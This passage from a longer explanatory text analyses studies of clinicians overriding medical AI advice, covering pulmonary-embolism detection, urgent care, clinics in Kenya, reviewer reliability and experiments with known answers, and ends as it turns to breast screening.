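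The radiologist Shlomit Goldberg-Stein and her colleagues published the results in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the reviewers sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of disagreements and with the AI in 11.3%. They sided with the radiologist 89.8% of the time when only the radiologist had reported a clot, and 85.6% of the time when only the AI had flagged one.

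The second figure is weaker support for radiologists' rejections than it appears. Of every 100 flags they rejected, about 86 were false alarms and 14 were real clots. If a missed clot is five times as bad as a false alarm, the weight used in the North and South example, the benefit of the rejections (about 86) only slightly exceeded the harm (about 72). At a weight above 5.9, the rejections did net harm.

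Goldberg-Stein had presented an earlier count of the same 32,501 scans at a conference in December 2024. It was much kinder to the AI.

| | Presented in 2024 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which reviewers upheld the radiologist | 77.0% (545 of 708) | 88.7% |
| Rejected flags that marked real clots | 37% | 14.4% |
| Weight of a missed clot above which rejecting flags did net harm | 1.7 | 5.9 |

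At a weight of five, rejecting flags was clearly harmful by the first count and slightly beneficial by the second, although the patients, scans and radiologists' decisions were the same. Neither article explains the revision. The reviewers may have looked again at the doubtful scans, or the team may have changed its rules about what counts as a clot. Either way, a hospital that acts on figures from expert review should keep every version of the reviewers' verdicts and check whether its conclusion still holds after a second review.

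Interpreting differences in disagreement rates between patient groups also requires verdicts on who was right. Williams, Gandomi and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic disparities in diagnostic discordance between radiologists and a commercial AI algorithm*, examined 29,492 Northwell scans from almost the same period. The odds of a disagreement were 65% higher for patients over 65 and 25% higher for Black patients. The extra disagreements could come from unequal AI performance, as Williams and colleagues conclude, but they could equally come from radiologists' mistakes or from scans that are harder for both to read. Northwell's reviewers had already decided who was right in each disagreement, so breaking down their verdicts by age and race would help identify the cause.

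### What disagreements alone can establish

Northwell's reviewers looked at about 2% of the scans. That is enough to say how much more accurate the radiologists were than the AI, for a simple reason. Suppose that every one of *n* cases has a right answer, and sort the cases into four groups:

- *a*, in which clinician and AI are both right
- *b*, in which only the clinician is right
- *c*, in which only the AI is right
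- *d*, in which both are wrong

The clinician's accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/*n* and the AI's is (*a* + *c*)/*n*. Subtract one from the other and *a* disappears:

**accuracy gap = (b − c)/n.**

Only disagreements remain in the formula, so the agreed cases need no review. Applying the 2026 percentages to 708 disagreements gives *b* ≈ 628 and *c* ≈ 80. The gap is 548/32,501, or 1.7 percentage points in the radiologists' favour, give or take 0.2 for chance. The 2024 verdicts give 382/32,501, or 1.2 points. Revising the verdicts moved the result by about three times the margin for chance, so the main source of uncertainty is the reviewers' verdicts rather than the number of scans.

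If the radiologists saw every AI result, then all 708 disagreements were overrides and, with all errors weighted equally, the override effect was (80 − 628)/708, or −0.77.

These results don't establish how accurate either the radiologists or the AI were. The two agreed on about 31,800 scans, and the review of disagreements cannot divide those between *a* and *d*. Under the formula, the radiologists could have been right on anywhere from 2% to 99.8% of scans. Nobody believes the 2% figure, but that is because of general knowledge about radiologists, not evidence from the review.

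This affects a figure that Goldberg-Stein quoted when the paper came out. She said radiologists working with the AI had a sensitivity of 99.2%, meaning that they found 99.2% of the real clots. Carey gives 3,137 scans with confirmed clots, so radiologists would have missed about 25. The published percentages imply that radiologists rejected roughly 185 flags, of which 14.4%, or about 27, marked real clots. The two numbers are close enough to suggest that the 99.2% counts a clot as missed only if the AI found it. That would leave out the clots that both missed, which are among the roughly 29,000 scans that both called clear.

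The true sensitivity depends on how many such clots there were.

| Clots missed by both | Share of scans both called clear | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 99.0% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 98.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 90.5% |

The second row shows the expected result if radiologists and the AI miss clots independently. The AI missed about 15% of the confirmed clots. If it also missed 15% of those that radiologists overlooked, the 27 it caught would be 85% of about 32, leaving about five that nobody found. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a tiny clot on a blurred scan is hard for anyone to see, and a radiologist who has seen the AI's all-clear may look less carefully. Both effects would push the number above five, and estimating how far above requires reviewing some of the scans on which radiologists and the AI agreed.

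### Urgent care, where reviewers preferred the AI

Reviewers reached the opposite conclusion at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent-care clinic. Before each video visit, software from the company K Health asks the patient roughly 25 questions in a chat, reads the medical record, and proposes a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The doctor then talks to the patient and decides. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared the software's recommendations with the doctors' in 461 visits from summer 2024, mostly for coughs, colds and urinary symptoms.

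The doctor and the AI differed in 199 visits, or 43%. That is about 20 times Northwell's rate, partly because a single difference in a dose or a laboratory test was enough to count. Two experienced physicians independently reviewed each of these visits, spending about 20 minutes on the chat, the transcript and both sets of decisions. They scored the doctor and the AI separately as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their scores for either the doctor or the AI were more than one level apart, a third reviewer joined them to discuss the case, but the three did not have to agree.

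The team also reviewed 85 of the 262 visits in which the doctor and AI had agreed, and weighted them to represent all 262. Across the whole sample, the AI's plan scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctor's in 11.3%, and they tied in the rest. The equivalent of (*b* − *c*)/*n* is therefore −9.5 percentage points. Reviewers rated 4.6% of the doctors' plans and 2.8% of the AI's as potentially harmful. Both plans were inadequate or worse in about 5% of visits. These were roughly a quarter of the visits in which the doctor's plan was inadequate or worse, and a review of disagreements alone could have missed many of them.

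The two reviews differ in at least four ways besides specialty, so they don't show that AI does better than doctors in urgent care and worse in radiology.

A disagreement is an override only if the clinician had seen the AI's output. At Cedars-Sinai, clinicians had to scroll down to find it, and nobody knows how many did, so many of the 199 disagreements were probably not overrides. In radiology, *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a quality team at another health system with Aidoc software. The team looked for scans that the AI had flagged with high probability and the radiologist had reported as clear without opening the AI's result. They found 46, and the flag was right in 26 of them (57%). At Northwell, 14% of rejected flags were right, or 37% on the earlier count. The comparison is rough, since the 46 included suspected brain bleeds and neck fractures as well as lung clots. But when a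 clot detector was run on lung scans that radiologists had already reported without its help, the radiologists had missed 60 clots and the software missed 23. When an AI and a clinician disagree, the AI is right much more often if the clinician has not seen its output than if the clinician has considered it and still disagrees.

The reviewers' standard also favored the AI, because an "optimal" plan had to follow clinical guidelines and K Health had built guideline rules into its software. When the AI's plan was rated better, it was often because the doctor had skipped a urine culture or prescribed antibiotics for a virus. Urinary complaints made up about a fifth of visits but accounted for nearly two thirds of the AI's lead. For respiratory complaints, the AI's plan was better in 15.9% of visits and the doctor's in 11.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. For vaginal complaints, the two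 were level. The AI's better plans still matter, because needless antibiotics do harm, but their advantage came largely from following rules, which a simple checklist might also have achieved.

The AI at Cedars-Sinai also had easier cases than the doctors did. Zeltzer and colleagues included only symptoms on which earlier work had found the AI accurate. In 133 further visits, the software withheld its advice because it could not determine with enough confidence whether the patient needed an emergency department, but the doctors still had to treat those patients.

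Finally, the reviewers in the two studies had reasons to favour different sides. K Health paid for the urgent-care study, and its employees adjudicated the cases and could tell from the format which plan was the AI's. At Northwell, radiologists judged the work of radiologists in the same health system. Neither group has been proven unfair, but favouring the AI in the urgent-care study or the radiologists at Northwell would have pushed the result in the direction it went.

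In some cases the doctor did better than the AI because of information that emerged during the visit, after the AI had given its advice. Patients changed their story during the call, or mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection they had left out of the chat. In a few cases the doctor could see on screen that the AI's diagnosis was wrong, for example because a red eye was a burst blood vessel. A hospital that uses such a system should expect and want overrides like these.

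### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

A clinic may care more about whether clinicians catch the AI's dangerous mistakes than about which of the two is right more often. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. A clinical officer writes up the visit, presses a button, and receives comments from the language model GPT-4o. The officer can then revise the notes or leave them unchanged. This sequence records the clinician's opinion before the advice, which most hospital logs don't.

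Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). They considered 37 of these a major concern and 78 a minor one. The most common problems were an unsuitable medicine and a failure to mention a serious possible diagnosis. Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, and did not act on it in 48.

The reviewers had also found risks to the patient, such as a wrong drug, in 547 of the clinicians' original notes. The AI often pointed out these risks.

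| | Clinician acted on the advice, at least in part | Clinician did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful advice** | 67 (58%) | 48 |
| **Helpful advice about a risk in the clinician's own notes** | 118 (25%) | 362 |

(Agweyu and colleagues give 22% for the second row. Their figure appears to include 58 further visits in which the clinician left a risk in place but the AI had offered no helpful guidance on it.)

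Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, which would mean that overrides were removing the wrong recommendations. But the two rows measure different things. The team later audited the 37 major cases and found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" that advice by doing nothing. Following helpful advice meant changing the notes, and in 62% of all visits clinicians made no change in response to the AI. Much of the gap between 58% and 25% could therefore reflect clinicians' reluctance to edit their notes. A fairer test would compare how often clinicians follow harmful and helpful suggestions that are new to them.

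The right-hand column, which covers cases where clinicians did not act on the AI's advice, is more troubling. They avoided a harmful recommendation 48 times and left a known risk in place 362 times. Not all 362 would have ended badly, as the reviewers rated most of the risks in the original notes as mild or moderate. Still, these clinics seem to have had more to gain from getting clinicians to read good advice than from further warnings about bad advice.

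The clinics' own quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the 115 harmful recommendations and found no patient who had come to harm. Clinicians had acted on 67 of them, too few to rule out a true injury rate as high as 4%. The records might also miss patients who got worse and went to a different clinic. A later Kenyan trial, which had its own expert review, directly measured what happened to patients.

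### How far to trust the reviewers

All of these results depend on the reviewers being right. Researchers usually check this by measuring how often two reviewers agree, with a statistic called kappa. It is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In the medication studies that Poly and colleagues collected, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, which is very high.

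Reviewers agree much less when they have to judge causes. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three reviewers at a Canadian hospital judged what had caused patients' bad outcomes. The kappas for the three pairs of reviewers were 0.14, 0.30 and 0.33, and rose to between 0.62 and 0.76 only after the reviewers rated the cases again. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a study of patients who died in hospital, agreement was good on whether medical care had injured a patient but only fair on whether the injury could have been prevented. Judging whether an override made the outcome worse is closer to judging whether an injury could have been prevented, because both require the reviewer to imagine a different decision.

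Agreement after a discussion should count for less than agreement before it. The kappa of 0.76 reported in the urgent-care study is for final scores. In 114 of the 199 disagreements, the first two reviewers had been at least two levels apart on a four-level scale, such as when one called a plan optimal and the other called it inadequate.

High agreement among reviewers does not prove that they are right. Reviewers who follow the same written criteria will agree with each other even when the criteria are poor, and reviewers at another hospital who follow different criteria will agree just as well on different judgments. Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, though some of that range reflects different alerts and different doctors.

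A single reviewer is particularly unreliable when one answer is rare. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) had 30 physicians rate 319 case reports to find out how many reviewers must blame medical care for a bad outcome before the chance that it really was to blame passes 50%, 75% or 95%. The same question applies to rejected clot flags. If 15% of them mark real clots, and each reviewer independently judges any scan correctly 80% of the time, a rejected flag that one reviewer calls a real clot has only about a 41% chance of being one.

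| Reviewers who all say the flag was right | Chance that it was right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 98% |

A lone reviewer who sides with the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. This is a problem for the Kenyan review, in which a second doctor read only 10% of the visits. If its reviewers judged 5% of safe responses harmful, they would have reported a harm rate of nearly 5% even if the AI had never given harmful advice. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, although no reviewer read more than about 120 of the 1,469 visits.

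Adding reviewers helps less if they have the same habits. A radiologist trained to regard a certain faint shadow as an artefact will agree with a colleague who dismissed it, and so will a third radiologist from the same department. If the shadow was a clot, the AI's correct alert will be recorded as a false alarm. Reviewers from the same organisation may also play down harm to protect colleagues, a risk noted in *Adverse events in prehospital emergency care*, a study in which ambulance nurses reviewed their own organisation's records.

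Better blinding removes part of the problem, because reviewers cannot favour the AI's result or the original report if they have seen neither. In a planned study of lung-clot software, *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, specialist radiologists will read four months of consecutive scans before they see either one, and will ask a colleague about uncertain scans. Because they will read every scan from those months, they can also find clots that both the AI and the original report missed. The drawback is that they must read a large number of scans, most of which will show no clot.

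Scans that reviewers cannot settle need their own category. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* describes a panel of senior radiologists who excluded any case they could not settle. Every remaining case then has a clear answer, but clinicians and AI probably disagree most often on the excluded ones. A hospital that excludes such cases will be left with the obvious mistakes and will overestimate how often its reviewers can tell whether the clinician or the AI was right.

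Hindsight also distorts verdicts. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that reviewers who know how a case ended tend to think the right diagnosis was more obvious at the time than it was. A reviewer who knows that the patient collapsed a week after going home will find the clot easier to see and the radiologist's decision harder to excuse. A careless dismissal may pass as sound judgement if the patient does well.

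Hiding the outcome from reviewers keeps it from biasing their judgment, but it also removes evidence. A later scan, for example, may help show whether the patient had a clot. Reviewers can avoid this problem by working in two stages. They first read the chart up to the moment of the decision and judge whether the override was reasonable, then read the rest and judge whether it was correct. A hospital would respond differently to a reasonable override that turned out to be wrong than to a careless one that happened to be right.

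Blinding reviewers does not give them facts that nobody wrote down. A doctor may override an allergy alert because the patient has just told her that he took the same drug last year without trouble. If she does not record this, a reviewer will see only that she gave the drug to a patient listed as allergic. In the later Boston study, doctors gave a reason for only 28% of the interaction alerts they overrode, and the reason was usually "will monitor". The urgent-care reviewers had a transcript of each visit but no video, so they could not see the patient's red eye.

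In Kenya, the reviewers found safety concerns in 14% of the clinicians' best-written original notes and in 63% of the worst-written. Clinicians who write poor notes may well give poor care, but some may have examined the patient properly and recorded little of it. A reviewer who has only the notes cannot tell the two apart.

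## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Expert reviewers have to work out after the event whether the clinician or the AI was right, and they often disagree. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using cases with an established diagnosis. She shows them to clinicians together with an AI's advice and scores every final decision. This lets her count the cases in which the clinician and the AI make the same error, which a review of disagreements misses. If the clinicians also diagnose each case without the AI, she can see how the advice changed their decisions.

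These experiments measure wrong answers rather than harm, because the decisions made in them don't affect any patient's outcome. They also require cases on which experts agree, which tend to be the easier ones.

### Middle-ear disease

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) showed 100 photographs of eardrums to three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents. The clinicians diagnosed each image as a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, with an AI's answer beside each one. The AI was right on 95 of the 100. Across the 1,300 pairs of diagnoses, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 64% to 90%.

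In 499 pairs, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First diagnosis differed from the AI's** | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 | 499 of 1,300 |
| **Clinician then accepted the AI's answer** | 50 (65.8%) | 157 (84.0%) | 188 (79.7%) | 395 (79.2%) |
| **Right after accepting** | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
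| **Right after rejecting** | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 8 of 48 (16.7%) | 33 of 104 (31.7%) |
| **Right diagnoses that became wrong** | 15 | 11 | 20 | 46 |

The 95.9% depends heavily on the software, because an accepted answer is right exactly when the AI is right. The published counts imply that clinicians were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong, despite the 31.7%. The AI was right in about 445 of the 499 disagreements, and clinicians rejected roughly 15% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. The 31.7% is low because right advice outnumbered wrong advice by about eight to one, so most of the advice they rejected was right.

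Suppose the same clinicians, with the same two rejection rates, had 1,000 disagreements with a less accurate AI.

| AI right in | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Share of rejections that hit wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **89% of disagreements (as in the study)** | 134 | 77 | 37% |
| **70%** | 105 | 210 | 67% |
| **50%** | 75 | 350 | 82% |

(The 37% is higher than 31.7% because a few clinicians rejected a wrong answer and then chose another wrong one.) A hospital that buys better software should therefore expect a smaller share of its overrides to be right, even if its clinicians judge as well as before.

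With the AI, senior residents reached 93.8% accuracy and professors 89.7%, partly because the professors accepted less of the advice. If the clinicians had always followed the AI, they would have made 64 more correct diagnoses: 42 by junior residents, 16 by professors and six by senior residents. The study included only three professors, so it is weak evidence about professors in general.

In 13 of the 46 cases where a right diagnosis became wrong, the clinician had initially disagreed with the AI, which was wrong, and most of these clinicians probably adopted its answer. In the other 33, the clinician and the AI had agreed on the right answer, but three months later the clinician saw that answer on the screen and chose a different one. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary variability of a person reading the same image twice. Strictly, these 33 cases are also overrides, although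 they are not included in the count of 104 rejections. With them included, only about a quarter of all overrides were right.

If clinicians change their minds this easily, some of the corrections credited to the AI may also have happened by chance, or because the residents learned more ear medicine in three months. The study had no control group reading the images twice without the AI, which would have measured this. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer), 9% of changed decisions also went from right to wrong despite correct AI advice. The paper suggests instead that experienced examiners may distrust the AI, but neither study can distinguish distrust from random changes of mind.

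The answer key also has a weakness, because the same two specialists labelled both the 7,335 images that trained the AI and the 100 that tested it. The team discarded every image on which the two disagreed and did not record how many there were. The AI may therefore have learned these specialists' labelling habits as well as the signs of ear disease, and a third specialist might have agreed with some of the professors' overrides that were counted as wrong.

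### Accepting good advice and resisting bad

The two rejection rates are more useful than the share of overrides that were right, because they depend less on how often the AI errs. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used a similar pair of measures with 223 dermatologists who judged whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. They measured how often dermatologists who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often those who were initially right kept their answer when the advice was wrong.

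The same pair of figures can be calculated for the ear-disease study and for *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 21 eardrum images to 259 Swedish primary-care doctors and medical students, first without advice and then straight afterwards with it. They made up the AI's advice so that it was right on 18 images and wrong on three.

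| | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Yi and colleagues** | about 85% | about 70% |
| **Hedman and colleagues** | 51% | 46% |
| **Küper and colleagues** | 10% | 86% |

(The 51% comes from Hedman and colleagues' table of decisions. Their accuracy figures imply that it should be higher.)

The dermatologists were hard to mislead and even harder to help, and the AI raised their accuracy by only one percentage point. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of the Swedish doctors and students fell from 41% to 25%. A hospital would need to respond to the two groups in opposite ways.

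Timing may explain part of the difference. The dermatologists gave an answer and then saw the advice on the same lesion, the Swedish participants finished all 21 images first, and the ear clinicians waited three months. People may defend an answer more stubbornly when they have only just given it. The three studies differ in too many other ways to settle whether they do, but if they do, a hospital that asks clinicians to record their opinions before an alert appears could make overrides more common by asking.

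### Unsafe doses in intensive care

Treatment decisions rarely have a known right answer. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by testing only whether doctors would stop plainly dangerous AI advice from being followed.

Thirty-eight doctors each visited six simulated patients with sepsis, making 228 trials. The room held a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctor set the doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed the AI's doses, which the researchers had made up, and the doctor could revise the plan. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations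 and two unsafe ones.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In 92% of unsafe trials, they either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, but the 29% leaves out requests for a senior opinion. Doctors made such requests in 36% of safe trials, so the comparable figure for safe recommendations is between 36% and 65%. Before seeing any advice, they had wanted help in 40% of trials.

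Defining an "unsafe" dose is harder because there is no agreed best dose. Before they saw the advice, the doctors prescribed widely different amounts for the same mannequin. The researchers therefore used extreme doses, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. Independent specialists checked that most clinicians would find these doses inappropriate. Festor and colleagues accept that, because the errors were so obvious, the experiment may overestimate how often doctors would catch a real one.

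The definition also favors current practice. An AI that improved on what doctors do now would sometimes recommend doses that most of them would reject. Stopping such a dose would count as a success in this experiment, even though it would leave the patient worse off. Conversely, the 29% may include good decisions, because a "safe" dose is not necessarily the best one and a doctor who stopped it may have had a better plan.

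In one unsafe trial per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. The AI also displayed four kinds of explanation for its advice, which seem to have done little to expose the errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 19 doctors whose eye movements the team could record. These doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommended dose and not to the explanations, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more. They probably recognised an absurd dose on sight, which would not help them with a dose that was only somewhat too high.

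### Advice adaptation

Stopping a recommendation is not the same as ignoring it. Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each doctor moved towards the AI:

**influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose).**

A doctor who plans 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, sees the AI recommend 300 and settles on 150 has moved 50 of the 200 millilitres towards the recommendation, so the AI's influence is 0.25. A log would record this as an override. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, even though doctors stopped unsafe advice almost three times as often.

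Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied this kind of partial influence in more detail. The lead researcher had earlier described clinicians "negotiating" with sepsis advice, and the new experiment tested whether negotiating improved their decisions. In it, 228 American critical-care physicians each saw at least four of six complicated cases from real hospital records, including one without AI. For each case, they could choose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for the next four hours. Five experts had already scored every option from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the AI's output, and the top-scoring options counted as optimal.

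Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal plan 56.3% of the time. Always following the recommendation would have been optimal 31.8% of the time, 24.5 points lower. Physicians without any advice chose an optimal plan 47.1% of the time, so ignoring the AI would account for about 15 of those points. The other nine are the apparent benefit of seeing the advice, but chance could explain them (p = 0.077). Physicians who instead received a list of options to consider or to avoid did no better than those without the AI.

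Physicians who saw the single recommendation adopted it in 26.8% of decisions and overrode it in the other 73%. Without seeing it, physicians had picked the same plan 8.0% of the time. With harm defined as a plan that was not optimal, the earlier formula gives an override effect of about −0.33, so overriding the AI was clearly the better policy on these cases.

The AI still influenced many of those overrides. Sivaraman and colleagues looked at plans one step away from the recommended one, such as the same fluids with a different choice of blood-pressure drugs. When the advice was poor, physicians chose these neighbouring plans in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without the AI, and the neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. When the advice was good, physicians chose neighbouring plans less often than without the AI, probably because some had moved to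 the recommended plan. The researchers use the term *advice adaptation* for cases where a clinician reconsiders the case because of the advice and changes the plan without adopting what the AI proposed.

One of the six patients, for example, was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. After physicians saw the AI's recommendation, the share who chose to make her blood-pressure drugs depend on how she responded to fluid rose by 24 percentage points. The AI could not have recommended this, because its options included no conditional plans. A log would record every such decision as a rejection, although the advice may well have prompted many of them.

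The evidence for adaptation is weaker than the evidence on overall accuracy. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and the increase in neighbouring plans under poor advice was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.09), though the contrast between good and poor advice was. All the results also come from six cases, chosen because they were complex. Across 6,928 past patients, the same AI's recommendations appeared better than the treating doctors' decisions. The "right answer" was again expert opinion. The five experts had to discuss 28 of the 88 options because their scores were too far apart, and in some cases even the best option scored only 5 out of 7.

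An AI's influence can also harm patients when the clinician appears to have overridden it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation in which trainee doctors first assigned each scan to a risk category and then decided how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of cases where the AI was wrong but the trainee picked the right category, the trainee still changed the patient's management to match the AI. Scoring only the category would have counted these cases as successful overrides.

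### Learning from patients who recover

Hospitals often hope that clinicians will override AI more wisely once they see how their patients fared. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians unusually good conditions for learning this way. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, deciding whether to give each one a new drug and immediately seeing whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

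The researchers ran two versions of the experiment, with 223 physicians in all. In the first, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, it had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. A rating of 100 means completely effective.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug works (105 physicians): patients treated** | 89% | 56% | |
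| **Average rating of the drug** | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Drug does nothing (118 physicians): patients treated** | 78% | 37% | |
| **Average rating of the drug** | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians mostly followed the labels, and afterwards they still believed the drug worked better in the patients the AI had labeled sensitive. In the first version, many patients therefore did not get a useful drug. In the second, physicians also believed a useless drug had cured people.

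The physicians' own decisions helped to mislead them. They gave the effective drug to more of the "sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others, and the labels seemed correct. To test the labels fairly, a physician had to compare only treated patients, and the average physician had just 27 in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, about one physician in three would see recovery rates at least 14 points apart by chance. A physician who started out trusting the AI therefore had little reason to stop. This is a milder form of selective outcomes, since the physicians' choices made the truth harder to find but did not hide it.

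The physicians' error in the second version is harder to excuse. The average physician saw about 19 untreated and 11 treated "barely sensitive" patients, who recovered at the same rate, and still rated the drug close to "moderately effective". Perhaps many physicians reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered, which a busy person may well mistake for the drug's effectiveness. In the "sensitive" group that percentage was 70, and both ratings are near it.

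Vinas and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that deferring to the AI's classification may have been sensible, much as doctors defer to guidelines, because the disease and drug were unknown and physicians were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. This could justify the treatment decisions, but it is less convincing for the ratings, because physicians assessed the drug after seeing the results.

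More feedback of the same kind is therefore unlikely to be enough. Feedback in clinical practice is also worse, because it arrives late, many patients never return, and illness varies from one patient to the next. For the radiologists who came to reject fewer clot flags over the years, their own habits may likewise have shaped the feedback that seemed to confirm those habits.

Feedback may work better when combined with explanations of the AI's advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies, medical and otherwise, that compared people, AI and the two together. When people received explanations but never learned the right answer, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, the two together tended to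 do better than either alone, although the estimate was also compatible with no benefit. Feedback without explanations, which Vinas and colleagues provided, made no clear difference. Only ten of the 74 studies included feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other features of those ten may explain the results.

A hospital could make this comparison for its clinicians with a report that pools many doctors' cases and compares treated patients who had one AI label with treated patients who had the other. The physicians in the experiment failed to make that comparison, and a monthly list of patients who recovered would mostly repeat the misleading pattern they saw. With real patients, the report would still need to account for confounding by severity.

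### From the experiment to the ward

Experimenters have to plant far more errors than a usable product would make, because clinicians would otherwise meet too few to study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the advice was right on the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* supports the direction of this result, reporting that clinicians did worse with incorrect advice in nearly all the studies that tested it. The total harm on a ward depends on how often incorrect advice appears there.

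In the intensive-care simulation, one recommendation in three was unsafe, and about 59% of the recommendations that doctors stopped were unsafe. That share would be much smaller at a lower error rate. If only 2% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones in every 1,000, so fewer than 6% of their stops would prevent an unsafe dose. Doctors would probably behave differently, though, because people who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them.

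Time pressure is easier to add. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. For half the images, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a genetic test. In about 7% of the assessments made with the AI, an expert switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. The countdown did not make these switches more frequent, but experts relied on the AI more and their errors were larger. The doctors in the intensive-care simulation had no time limit, so doctors on a real ward at night could do worse. The ear clinicians had a minute per image and typically took three seconds, which suggests that they hurried without being told to.

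Missing context has the opposite effect and tends to make overrides look less valuable than they are. In the ear and skin experiments, clinicians worked from images and could not question or examine a patient. In practice, a good override often depends on information the AI never had, such as the red eye that a doctor in the urgent-care study could see on her screen. Giving the clinician and the AI the same image removes one of the best reasons to overrule the AI.

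Clinicians also know that they are in a test. One physician in the sepsis experiment wrote that the AI made them feel "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The intensive-care researchers asked doctors after every recommendation whether they would stop it, which encourages suspicion and doesn't happen on an ordinary shift. But *Do as AI say*, a study of radiology advice, points out that an online test carries none of the risk of a real decision. Doctors may therefore give a case less thought. It is not clear which effect is larger. Studies of sepsis alerts on real wards involve real stakes, but the right answer in each case isn't known.

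## Later diagnoses as a check in breast screening

In breast screening, decisions affect real patients, and the right answer often emerges later. Programmes store every mammogram, and the readers, most of them radiologists, must formally decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Two or three years later, the programme invites her back. Registries record the cancers that doctors diagnose between rounds, known as *interval cancers*, and the next round of screening finds others. When readers reject an AI warning, the programme can therefore check later whether the woman turned out to have cancer.

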